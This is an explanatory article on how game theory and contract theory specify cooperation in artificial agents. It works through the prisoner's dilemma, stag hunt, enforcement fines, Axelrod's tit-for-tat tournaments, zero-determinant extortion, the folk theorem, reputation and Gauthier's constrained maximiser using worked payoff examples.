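# Game theory and contract theory as tools for specifying cooperation in artificial agents

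## What does it mean to specify cooperation as a game or a contract?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies how parties with different interests write agreements and how the terms affect what each party does. Since the 1980s, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have used both to specify formally how an artificial agent should cooperate. In this literature, an artificial agent is any program that chooses actions to pursue a goal. It can be a few lines of code that play a simple game for points, or a system that uses a large language model to negotiate in plain English for someone.

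Much of this work belongs to machine ethics. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, say the field aims to ensure that machines behave acceptably toward their human users, and perhaps toward other machines. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, instead describe it as trying to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Under either description, it differs from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers. Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes AI systems as objects that people use from AI systems as subjects with an ethics of their own. Allen and colleagues leave open whether a machine could be a genuine moral agent. Their engineering problem is to get it to act as if it were one, and engineers can work on that without a theory of consciousness or free will.

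### Why machine ethics turned to games

Allen and colleagues point out that engineers are very good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but that nobody has specified moral behaviour. We can judge a chess computer by whether it wins games and a robotic vacuum cleaner by whether it leaves floors clean. We have no similar standard for judging whether a household robot should rush to help a stranger if doing so will make its owner's errand late.

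A game specifies one part of morality by listing the players, the moves open to each, and a numerical payoff for each outcome. "Cooperate" then means a particular move, which a programmer can code and test in a tournament. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality* credits the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran tournaments between game-playing programs, with the working assumption that everything that matters about a player can go into a computer program. The entry also says that using game theory forces people to state what they expect ethics to achieve. Leben goes further in *Ethics for Robots*, arguing that engineers should judge an ethics algorithm by how well it solves the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and should work on that problem directly instead of simulating the psychology that evolved to solve it.

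The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists methods from game theory as one way to formalise ethics, alongside special-purpose logics of obligation and reward functions that a designer shapes with ethical aims in mind. Game theory applies when several agents interact and the result of one agent's action depends on what another does. It also meets a practical need because, as *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes, agents that respond to individual rewards have little incentive to cooperate as a group. The drawback is that a simulation's assumptions are in its code, where critics may have trouble finding them.

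The idea of specifying cooperation as a game or a contract goes back to Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Later works include Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992), Binmore's *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994) and Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Recent work includes experiments with language-model agents, such as *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, which had 1,152 human participants.

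### The payoff table

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* has a story about caps that needs no prisoners. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide whether to hand over a cap or keep it. Suppose that each values the cap in hand at 1 and the other's cap at 2, and that two caps are worth the sum. Handing over the cap is cooperating, and keeping it is defecting. With Rose choosing the row and Bill the column, the results are these, Rose's payoff first:

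| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Rose defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A payoff is a number that represents how well an outcome meets a player's own goals. In this game, each player's payoff starts at 1. When a player cooperates, it lowers that player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

If Bill hands over his cap, Rose gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If he keeps it, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it *strictly dominates* cooperating, meaning it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The same holds for Bill. Rose can choose using only her own payoffs, without knowing what Bill wants or whether he is clever.

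If both players defect, each gets 1, as shown in the bottom right-hand cell. That cell is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. A player who switched to cooperating there would drop from 1 to 0. It is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, because in every other cell at least one player is cooperating and would gain 1 by defecting. Yet both players would prefer the top left-hand cell, where each gets 2. Moving there from the bottom right-hand cell would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A situation in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate is a *social dilemma*.

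Requiring that no Pareto improvement remain is a weak standard, because in this game it rules out only mutual defection. If Rose gets 0 and Bill gets 3, moving to mutual cooperation would raise the total from 3 to 4 but lower Bill's payoff by 1, so it is not a Pareto improvement. A designer who requires nothing more therefore accepts the outcomes in which one player gets everything.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. A game has this general form whenever a lone defector gets the highest payoff, followed by players who both cooperate, players who both defect, and finally a lone cooperator. In this example, those payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

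The players in the table need not be selfish. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, members of a group who rationally pursue any goals at all may each achieve less than they could have. Two agents that raise money for different charities can get stuck in mutual defection as easily as two selfish agents. Making agents less selfish removes the dilemma only to the extent that it makes their goals agree. If Rose cared about the sum of both payoffs, for example, she would always cooperate, because the sum would be 4 rather than 3 when Bill cooperates and 3 rather than 2 when he defects. But then the table would no longer describe her, since its numbers are supposed to measure what she wants already.

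Some games used with language models leave no room for cooperation in this sense. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys training methods that set two versions of a model against each other. Both answer the same prompt, and each version's payoff is roughly the probability that a person prefers its answer. The two probabilities add up to one, so one version's gain is always the other's loss and no Pareto improvement exists. Such a game can produce a model whose answers hold up against any rival's, which is useful, but it does not address Rose and Bill's problem.

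### When cooperation is already an equilibrium

Cooperation can fail in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, argues that social contract theory should give more attention to the stag hunt, a game whose name comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. A hunter can catch a hare alone, and it is worth 3. Catching a stag requires both hunters and is worth 4 to each, while a hunter who tries it alone gets 0. Each hunter's best reply is to hunt whatever the other hunts, so the game has two Nash equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one in which they hunt the stag.

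The risk of hunting stag alone discourages cooperation. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects a payoff of 2 from hunting stag and is guaranteed 3 from hunting hare, so the hunter chooses hare. With these payoffs, hunting stag is worth the risk only if the hunter is at least 75% sure the other will too. Skyrms concludes that rational players need some trust to reach the better equilibrium.

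Trust does not help in the same way in the prisoner's dilemma, because Rose still gains 1 by keeping her cap even if she is certain that Bill will hand over his. Some critics, including Binmore, have concluded that the dilemma is the wrong model for problems of cooperation, since a problem whose solution is not an equilibrium cannot be solved. That seems a weak reason to drop the model, because the table may describe the situation correctly, and the sensible response may be to change the situation. Anyone who watches two agents fail to cooperate still needs to find out which game they are in, because reassurance helps in only one of them. A third kind of failure is incompetence. *AI Alignment* distinguishes failures of incentive, such as the prisoner's dilemma, from failures of coordination, such as a team of football robots that play badly together.

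### What a contract adds

If Rose and Bill only promise to swap, the payoffs in the table don't change, so defection is still dominant. A contract here means an enforceable promise, one that changes the payoffs or restricts the actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) recounts Edna Ullmann-Margalit's example of two soldiers, each at a mortar, who must choose whether to stay or flee, with the same payoffs as Rose and Bill. On her account, they need some way to chain themselves to their mortars, literally or figuratively. A literal chain restricts their actions by removing the option to defect, so only mutual cooperation remains.

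A fine changes the payoffs instead. Suppose Rose and Bill agree that whoever defects will pay 1.5 to a third party with the power to collect it. A lone defector now ends with 1.5 instead of 3, and two defectors end with minus 0.5 each. Cooperating yields 2 rather than 1.5 if the other cooperates, and 0 rather than minus 0.5 if the other defects, so it is now the dominant move. Any fine above 1 has this effect, because a player gains exactly 1 by defecting. Both have reason to sign if enforcement costs each of them less than 1, since the contract raises their payoffs from 1 each to 2 each.

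The exact terms of the fine matter. Many people would think it unfair to fine Rose for keeping her cap when Bill kept his. The philosopher Gregory Kavka distinguished *offensive* violations of an agreement, which break faith with a partner who can expect performance, from *defensive* ones, which respond to a partner who cannot. If the fine of 1.5 falls only on a player who defects against a cooperator, the lone defector still drops to 1.5, but mutual defection goes back to 1 each. Each player's best reply is now to do what the other does. The fairer fine has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and Rose should cooperate only if she is at least two-thirds sure that Bill will.

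Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, uses the same payoff table to argue that many contractual relations have the structure of the prisoner's dilemma when no state power enforces them, and that shoddy performance is a more realistic danger than outright breach. His example is plea bargaining in Germany, where lawyers repeatedly struck such deals although the law did not permit them. The judge could ignore the bargain, and the defendant could confess falsely and incriminate somebody innocent.

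Economists often study contracts between a *principal*, the party that wants a task done, and an *agent*, the party that does it and whose interests may differ. The principal usually cannot see everything the agent does, so it must tie the agent's pay to something it can observe.

### Three jobs for the same tools

People who apply games and contracts to ethics often have different aims. Some want to justify morality to an agent that cares only about its own payoffs. Hobbes's Foole is such an agent, and he holds that breaking a promise can be reasonable when the other side has already kept theirs. In the table, Bill has handed over his cap, and the Foole is choosing between a payoff of 2 for keeping his promise and 3 for breaking it. Anyone answering the Foole has to show either that guilt or other people's reactions would cancel the extra gain, or that rational choice does not always mean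 taking the larger payoff. Kavka called this attempt to justify morality the Reconciliation Project.

A programmer does not need to win that argument. The task may be only to specify the rule that one agent will follow, and the programmer can install that rule whether or not the Foole would accept it. Philipps lists the four rules available to an agent that can foresee its partner's move: always cooperate, always defect, do what the partner does, or do the opposite. A specification succeeds if the resulting agent behaves well among the agents it is likely to meet. Danielson tested his moral robots this way, in a tournament against amoral competitors. What counts as behaving well depends partly on whose payoffs matter. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) observes that if machines are merely tools for human ends, it may not matter that a rule leads a machine to sacrifice itself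 or lets others exploit it.

The remaining job is to design the setting in which agents meet. The designer decides who meets whom, what they can observe, and the payoffs from their actions, but doesn't change the agents themselves, which can be entirely selfish. The fine that Rose and Bill agreed on is a small example of such design. *AI Alignment* cites work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on changing the payoffs of general games to bring about Pareto improvements.

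A specification can do one of these jobs and fail at the others. "Always cooperate" is a complete specification, but an agent that follows it earns 0 against a defector, and a self-interested agent has no reason to adopt it. A fine of 1.5 for defecting gives every such agent a reason to cooperate, but only as long as somebody can detect the defection and collect the fine; otherwise, a lone defector gets 3 again.

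## When does repetition make cooperation pay?

Rose and Bill's problem changes if they expect to meet again. Suppose every day each gets a new cap in the colour the other wants. If Rose keeps hers today, Bill can keep his tomorrow, so she has to weigh one extra cap now against those she may lose later. *Direct reciprocity* means treating a partner based on how that partner has treated you. It can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player, provided another meeting is likely enough.

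How likely depends on the payoffs. Let δ, the *continuation probability*, be the chance after each round that the game goes on for another. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is five rounds when δ is 0.8. Suppose Bill cooperates until Rose defects once and then defects for the rest of the game, a rule that game theorists call *grim*. If Rose always cooperates, she gets 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). If she defects in the first round, she gets 3. Bill will defect from then on, so the best she can do is defect too and get 1 in each later round, which adds δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

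2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 3 + 4 = 7. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth about 3.3 and defecting about 3.7, so Rose should defect. She gains nothing by waiting to defect, because she faces the same comparison at the start of every round.

Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, gives the general threshold for δ as the gain from cheating a cooperator (here 3 − 2) divided by the gap between a lone defector's payoff and the payoff for mutual defection (here 3 − 1). In Rose and Bill's game, this equals what a player gives up by cooperating divided by what the partner gains. If giving a cap still lowered the giver's payoff by 1 but raised the other player's by 10, a δ of 1/10 would be enough. The same algebra applies when the game is certain to continue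 but the players are impatient. In that case, δ is the weight they put on the next round's payoff relative to this round's.

### Why a known last round is a problem

A game of exactly five rounds is as long as the average game at δ = 0.8, but in theory the players never cooperate in it. No rounds follow round five, so both players defect in it, as they would in a single game. Both can foresee this in round four, and since nothing they do then will change round five, they have no reason to cooperate in round four either. The same reasoning applies to round three, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*.

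The argument can start even if the players do not know the exact length of the game, as long as they know an upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper and a customer who are sure they will never complete more than a trillion transactions. If both know that limit, they know they would defect at the trillionth transaction, and the unravelling begins there. Cooperation can also unravel in a game with no upper limit if the players know in advance that δ will one day fall below the threshold and stay there.

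The argument is valid, but it assumes that each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Rose may have good reason to cooperate for most of a long game if she thinks there is a small chance that Bill will cooperate in return, or even a small chance that he thinks she thinks so. Oddly, the argument also requires each player to expect the other to defect in the fifth round after four rounds of mutual cooperation, although the same theory implied that both would defect in the first. People generally don't play this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they behave much the same in long games of known length as in games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

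### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Under grim, one defection ends cooperation for good. *Tit-for-tat*, which is milder, cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the round before. Rose can't profit by defecting against it at δ = 0.8 either. If she defects for ever, she gets 7, as she did against grim. If she defects once and then goes back to cooperating, she gets 3, then 0 while Bill retaliates, and then 2 per round for as long as the game lasts. That comes to 9.4, less than the 10 she gets by always cooperating.

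Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) describes the first, for which Axelrod recruited mainly experts in game theory, who submitted 14 programs. Each program played a long repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were 5 for a lone defector, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score.

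The entrants to the second tournament knew this result and could plan for it, as Axelrod explains in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). There were 63 programs, and the entrants did not know when a match would end. The announced chance of stopping after any given move was 0.00346, although Axelrod actually drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. Tit-for-tat won again. With these payoffs the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), which is again 1/2, and the announced rules put δ at almost 0.997. The tournament therefore gives little evidence about when reciprocity is worthwhile, because it compared rules in a setting where δ was far above the threshold.

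Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success mainly to three traits. It is *nice* (it never defects first), *provocable* (it answers a defection at once) and *forgiving* (it cooperates again as soon as its partner does). He thought it also helped that the rule was simple and was not aimed at outscoring its partner, which it can't do because it defects only in reply to a defection. It won by reaching outcomes that were good for both sides with many different partners, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

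Later work suggests that tit-for-tat's victory depended partly on chance. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original Fortran code of all 63 programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won most of the others. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of cycles of retaliation and stops cooperating with partners that seem random or hostile. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so with different random numbers Borufsen's program might have won.

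Tit-for-tat's success depended more on the field of opponents than on luck. Programs in the second tournament cooperated 75% of the time on average, partly because many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with tit-for-tat. When one to four newer strategies joined this field, tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments, depending on how many joined. But when Knight and colleagues put the original programs into a field of 272 strategies, tit-for-tat did not make the top 16. The best of the original programs, Borufsen's, came 16th. Most of the leaders were strategies trained by machine learning, which cooperated well with one another while exploiting weaker opponents.

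In a 2004 tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, a team from Southampton showed how much the winner can depend on the other entrants. The team submitted more than half of the 223 programs. Its programs began each match with a coded series of moves to recognise one another. Most then sacrificed their own scores to help a designated master program and defected against everyone else, and the master won. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such helpers would soon die out if low scorers were removed from the population. Even so, a tournament score depends on both a rule and its opponents, so a designer who copies the winner also needs opponents like those it met.

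### What one mistake does

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments never made a move by accident. Suppose Rose and Bill both play tit-for-tat, and Rose once defects by mistake. In the next round Bill copies her defection, while Rose copies his earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round, so each gets 3 and 0 in turn, an average of 1.5 instead of the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lock them into mutual defection. If mistakes keep happening at any constant rate below one half, however small, the players end up spending equal time in all four cells of the payoff table. Their average payoff is then also 1.5, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

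One of several repairs is *generous tit-for-tat*, which always returns cooperation but forgives some defections at random. If Bill forgives too often, a player does better by always defecting against him. In a very long game, that player averages 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, where q is the share of defections Bill forgives. Cooperation averages 2, so q can be at most 1/2. In a shorter game the limit is lower, because the 3 that the defector earns in the first round, before Bill can retaliate, counts for more. At δ = 0.8 a permanent defector earns 7 + 8q in total and a cooperator earns 10, so Bill can forgive at most three defections in eight.

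*Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 2 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. It therefore cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round. *Contrite tit-for-tat* tracks who is at fault. A player who defects without provocation loses its good standing, accepts one round of punishment without retaliating, and then regains it. The table shows how two players of each kind play after Rose's mistake in round 2.

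| Round | Tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| 2 | Only Rose defects | Only Rose defects | Only Rose defects |
| 3 | Only Bill defects | Only Bill defects | Both defect |
| 4 | Only Rose defects | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| 5 | Only Bill defects | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

Martin Nowak and Sigmund simulated an evolving population of rules, with occasional random newcomers. Steady mutual cooperation emerged in 90% of the runs, and rules close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated more than 90% of those cooperative populations. Win-stay, lose-shift succeeds partly because it exploits unconditional cooperators. If a player using it defects by mistake against someone who always cooperates, the player gets a higher score and keeps defecting. This stops unconditional cooperators from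 multiplying, so defectors have fewer players to exploit.

With Rose and Bill's payoffs, however, win-stay, lose-shift fails to deter defection. A permanent defector facing it gets 3 and 1 in turn, because the other player tries cooperating again every second round. That averages 2, the same as mutual cooperation, but since the 3 comes first, defecting is slightly better for any δ below 1. At δ = 0.8 it is worth about 10.6, against 10 for cooperating. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) state in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that the benefit of cooperation must be more than twice its cost, and here it is exactly twice. Contrite tit-for-tat doesn't have this problem, but it copes badly when a player misperceives the other's move. If Bill wrongly believes that Rose has cheated him, he punishes her. She knows she did nothing wrong and punishes him back, and the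 punishment continues because each believes the other is at fault.

Noise also changes the tournament's results. When Knight and colleagues gave every move of the original 63 programs a 1% chance of flipping, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program came tenth, and tit-for-tat finished below it. The comparison is a little unfair to the entrants, who would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had known moves could go wrong.

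### Extortion and generosity

A simple rule can force a partner in this game to accept an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012) proved this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, after three decades in which most people had assumed it was impossible. They studied endless games and rules that look back only one round. Such a rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. For certain choices of these probabilities, a determinant in the formula for the players' long-run average payoffs becomes zero, so these rules are called *zero-determinant strategies*. The two averages must then lie on a straight line that the rule's user has chosen, whatever the partner does. A partner with a longer memory has no advantage against these strategies.

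A formula in Hilbe and colleagues yields an especially simple case for Rose and Bill. Rose never cooperates after Bill defects, and after he cooperates she does so with probability 0.8. In other words, she plays tit-for-tat but fails to return one favour in five. Suppose Bill cooperates in a share y of all rounds. Rose then cooperates in a share 0.8y. Each starts from the mutual-defection payoff of 1, loses 1 for each act of cooperation and gains 2 for each one received, so their averages are

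Rose: 1 + 2y − 0.8y = 1 + 1.2y

Bill: 1 + 1.6y − y = 1 + 0.6y.

Whatever y is, Rose's surplus above 1 is twice Bill's. Bill does best for himself by always cooperating, which gives him 1.6 and Rose 2.2, more than the 2 she would get from honest cooperation.

Bill can refuse by defecting until she relents, though he also loses his own surplus. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusal makes sense only if Bill thinks Rose is watching and might change her rule. If she has fixed her rule and stopped watching, he gains nothing by resisting.

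Extortion does badly in a population where successful rules spread, because extortioners then meet each other. Two extortioners hold each other to zero surplus, so each gets 1. Hilbe and colleagues found that evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations, of about ten players or fewer in their simulations. In larger populations, extortion was at most a step towards cooperation, since extortioners could spread by chance among unconditional defectors and more cooperative rules could then replace them.

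Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the winners included zero-determinant rules of the opposite kind, called *generous*, which make their user bear the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. Suppose Rose always returns cooperation and forgives one defection in five. If Bill always cooperates, both get 2. If he defects in some share of the rounds, his average drops by 0.6 times that share and hers by 1.2 times, so he loses by defecting, though she loses twice as much. Simulated populations of 100 that began with extortionate rules evolved generous ones. When all rules with a one-round memory could compete, larger populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous rules than chance would predict.

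Stewart and Plotkin's condition for a generous zero-determinant rule to resist replacement also limits its generosity. It implies that, in a large population with these payoffs, the rule can forgive at most just under one defection in five, a much stricter limit than the one in two for generous tit-for-tat. At one in two, a player neither gains nor loses by defecting, so players in the cooperative equilibrium have no incentive to leave it or to stay.

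These results apply to populations whose members all adapt at the same rate. If two separate populations play each other and one adapts more slowly, extortion can last. In one simulation by Hilbe and colleagues, the slower population ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. A fixed program playing against a person who learns is similar to the slower population. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the games were long and people knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

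### What the folk theorem permits

Many different rules can sustain cooperation, which suggests that a repeated game has many equilibria. The *folk theorem*, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, describes which average payoffs these equilibria can produce. A pair of average payoffs is *feasible* if it is a weighted average of the cells in the payoff table. A player's *security level* is the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to, which in this game is 1, since anyone can get at least 1 by always defecting. The theorem is that for any feasible pair of payoffs that gives Rose and Bill more than 1 each, the repeated game has an equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs, provided that δ is close enough to 1 and both players see each other's past moves. The equilibrium can also be *subgame perfect*, which means that each player's strategy remains a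 best reply after any history, so nobody relies on a threat they would rather not carry out.

The proof uses grim punishment. The players agree on a sequence of moves that produces the chosen averages, and if either departs from it, both defect for ever. This threat is credible because permanent mutual defection is itself an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat's threat is usually not credible. For example, if Rose defects once by accident at δ = 0.8, Bill gets about 8.3 from then on if he retaliates and starts the alternating cycle, but 10 if he lets the mistake pass.

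Many of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose Rose and Bill repeat a three-round pattern: both cooperate in the first two rounds, and only Bill cooperates in the third. Rose averages 7/3 and Bill 4/3. If Bill ever refuses his part, both defect from then on. At δ = 0.9, Bill does best by following the pattern, even in the rounds when only he cooperates. Choosing a fair equilibrium therefore takes some principle beyond self-interest, such as a theory of bargaining.

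Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium, however high δ is. If Bill is going to defect whatever happens, Rose can only lose by cooperating. So repetition permits cooperation but does not select it. The choice between tit-for-tat and permanent defection shows why. At δ = 0.8, a player's expected total is

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays tit-for-tat** | 10 | 4 |
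| **Player always defects** | 7 | 5 |

Each rule is the best reply to itself, so repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In a population that mixes the two, tit-for-tat does better if more than a quarter of the players use it, and defection spreads if fewer do. The required share shrinks as games get longer, and at δ = 0.99 it is about 1%. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), an article by Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton, argues on this basis that reciprocity can get started in an asocial world, because a small cluster of reciprocators whose members meet often enough can grow among defectors. The cluster has to come from somewhere, and a designer may be able to supply it by installing tit-for-tat in a few agents at once. A single agent that tries tit-for-tat among defectors gets 4 instead of 5.

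Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak offer a partial argument that evolution favors cooperation. No rule can protect a population against every invading group of equal size. As δ approaches 1, however, rules that never defect first and retaliate immediately come close to that limit, and any rule that comes close must cooperate almost all the time in an endless game. The result depends on error-free play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a population of tit-for-tat players who sometimes make mistakes can lose out to an arbitrarily small group that makes fewer.

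### When partners rarely meet twice

Direct reciprocity doesn't help if Rose meets a stranger every day. *Indirect reciprocity*, which means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated others, may help. Suppose Rose saves 1 by refusing to help a stranger. Later, when she needs help herself, she loses a benefit of 2 if the potential helper has heard about the refusal. If the probability of that is q, she loses 2q on average, so helping can leave her better off only if q is more than 1/2.

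In general, q, the chance of knowing a partner's record, must exceed the cost of helping divided by the benefit. Sigmund reports this condition from a model he developed with Nowak, in which players sometimes give help and sometimes need it. A *discriminator* in the model helps everyone except those it knows refused to help at their last opportunity. The condition has the same form as the one for δ, the chance of meeting again. It is necessary but not sufficient, because reputations also need time to form. With Rose and Bill's costs and benefits and q = 0.8, discriminators hold out against defectors only if players take part in more than about 4.3 rounds on average. At q = 0.6, they need more than 11 rounds.

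Even then, cooperation may not last. In a population without defectors, players who help everyone do as well as discriminators, so their share can grow by chance. Once these unconditional helpers are too common, defectors can exploit them and take over. If a few defectors arrive early, however, they exploit the unconditional helpers until none are left, then die out among the remaining discriminators. Cooperation therefore lasts longer if small numbers of defectors keep arriving.

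A more basic fault of a simple record of who refused help is that it leaves out the reason. Suppose Bill refuses Carol, who has done nothing wrong, and Rose then refuses Bill because of it. Dan hears only that Rose refused somebody, so he refuses Rose. Rose loses a benefit of 2 for following the rule, so next time she would do better to help someone like Bill and protect her reputation. The same confusion can affect direct reciprocity. Sigmund describes a version of tit-for-tat that checks a new partner's latest move before the first round and defects if that move was a defection. It does not always beat ordinary tit-for-tat, because the new partner may have been punishing a defector.

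Dan could avoid the mistake if he knew whom Rose had refused. The economist Robert Sugden proposed a rule under which players lose their *good standing* only by refusing someone who is in good standing. Bill loses his by refusing Carol, but Rose keeps hers when she refuses Bill, and Dan should help her. To apply the rule, Dan needs Bill's record as well as Rose's, and to judge Bill he needs Carol's. More records leave more room for error. If Dan has not heard that Bill refused Carol, he will wrongly conclude that Rose has lost her good standing and refuse her in good faith. Dan will then lose his own standing with players who know that Rose was in the right.

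## Can an agent be built to cooperate even when cheating would pay?

If another meeting is likely enough, even a selfish player will cooperate with tit-for-tat. The philosopher David Gauthier therefore regarded tit-for-tat as morally neutral, since a player who follows it gives up nothing on balance. Peter Danielson, a philosopher who built on Gauthier's work, agreed. According to Philipps, he thought that reciprocity in repeated games is only a mechanism of selfishness, and that a test of morality needs a single dilemma with no prospect of later gain. Philipps finds this too strict, because reciprocity is one of the biological roots of morality. But if Rose and Bill meet only once and nobody will spread word of what they did, reciprocity gives them no reason to swap caps.

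### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Letting one player move first does not solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither expects the other to return it, so both lose their harvests. Suppose Rose moves first. If she hands over her cap, Bill gets 3 by keeping his and 2 by giving it to her. She expects him to keep it, so she keeps hers, and each gets 1. If she could see that Bill returns favours, she would hand over her cap and each would get 2. Bill therefore gains 1 by being someone who visibly returns favours, even though he could gain 1 more by cheating when his turn comes.

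Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) turns this thought into an argument that keeping agreements is rational. He starts from the standard premise that a rational agent, choosing on its own, maximises its expected payoff, and then compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the action with the highest payoff, given what it expects others to do. A *constrained maximiser* does its part in a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement if it expects the others to do theirs, even when cheating would bring a higher payoff. With anyone else, it behaves like a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier uses a separate theory of bargaining to determine which arrangements are fair.

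The next premise is that people can tell, at least some of the time, which disposition another person has. Constrained maximisers can therefore cooperate with each other and refuse to cooperate with cheats. If they do this well enough, and there are enough of them, an agent can expect a higher payoff from being one of them. Gauthier's last premise is that it is rational to act on any disposition that it is rational to have. He concludes that Hobbes's Foole is wrong and that a rational agent will keep its side of the bargain. Sugden notes in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that Gauthier uses the choice of a disposition only as a device for expressing the requirement that a rational disposition maximise the agent's payoff. The argument therefore does not require anyone literally to choose a disposition.

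### How well must agents recognise each other?

Gauthier calls agents *transparent* if everyone can see their dispositions, *opaque* if nobody can, and *translucent* if others can see them imperfectly. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and let q be the chance that one of them mistakes a cheat for its own kind and cooperates with it. In all other cases both players defect and get 1. An agent's expected payoff in Rose and Bill's game is then:

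| | Partner is a constrained maximiser | Partner is a straightforward maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximiser** | 1 + p | 1 − q |
| **Straightforward maximiser** | 1 + 2q | 1 |

Weighting the columns by r and 1 − r gives the averages:

Constrained: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

Straightforward: 1 + 2rq.

The constrained maximiser does better when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq. Dividing by rq gives

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

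Gauthier puts payoffs on a scale from 0 for a lone cooperator to 1 for a lone defector. Dividing the original payoff table by 3 does this and leaves the condition unchanged. If c is the payoff for mutual cooperation on that scale and d the payoff for mutual defection, his general condition is

p/q > (1 − d)/(c − d) + (1 − r)d/[r(c − d)],

and setting c = 2/3 and d = 1/3 gives the version above.

When half the population are constrained maximisers, p must be more than three times q for them to do better than straightforward maximisers. If they recognise each other two times in three and are cheated in one in five meetings with straightforward maximisers, they average about 1.23, and straightforward maximisers average 1.20. If their share falls to 40%, the averages are about 1.15 and 1.16, so straightforward maximisers do slightly better. The break-even share is three in seven. If only one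 agent in ten is a constrained maximiser, p must be more than 11 times q. Even in a population made up almost entirely of constrained maximisers, p must be more than twice q, so agents that cannot tell a cheat from a cooperator always do worse by being constrained. If agents are fully transparent, p is 1 and q is 0, and constrained maximisers do better as long as they have anyone else to cooperate with.

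As Sugden points out, Gauthier has not proved that constraint is better in every population. To apply his result to actual people, Gauthier relies on informal judgements about how translucent they are and how many of them are constrained.

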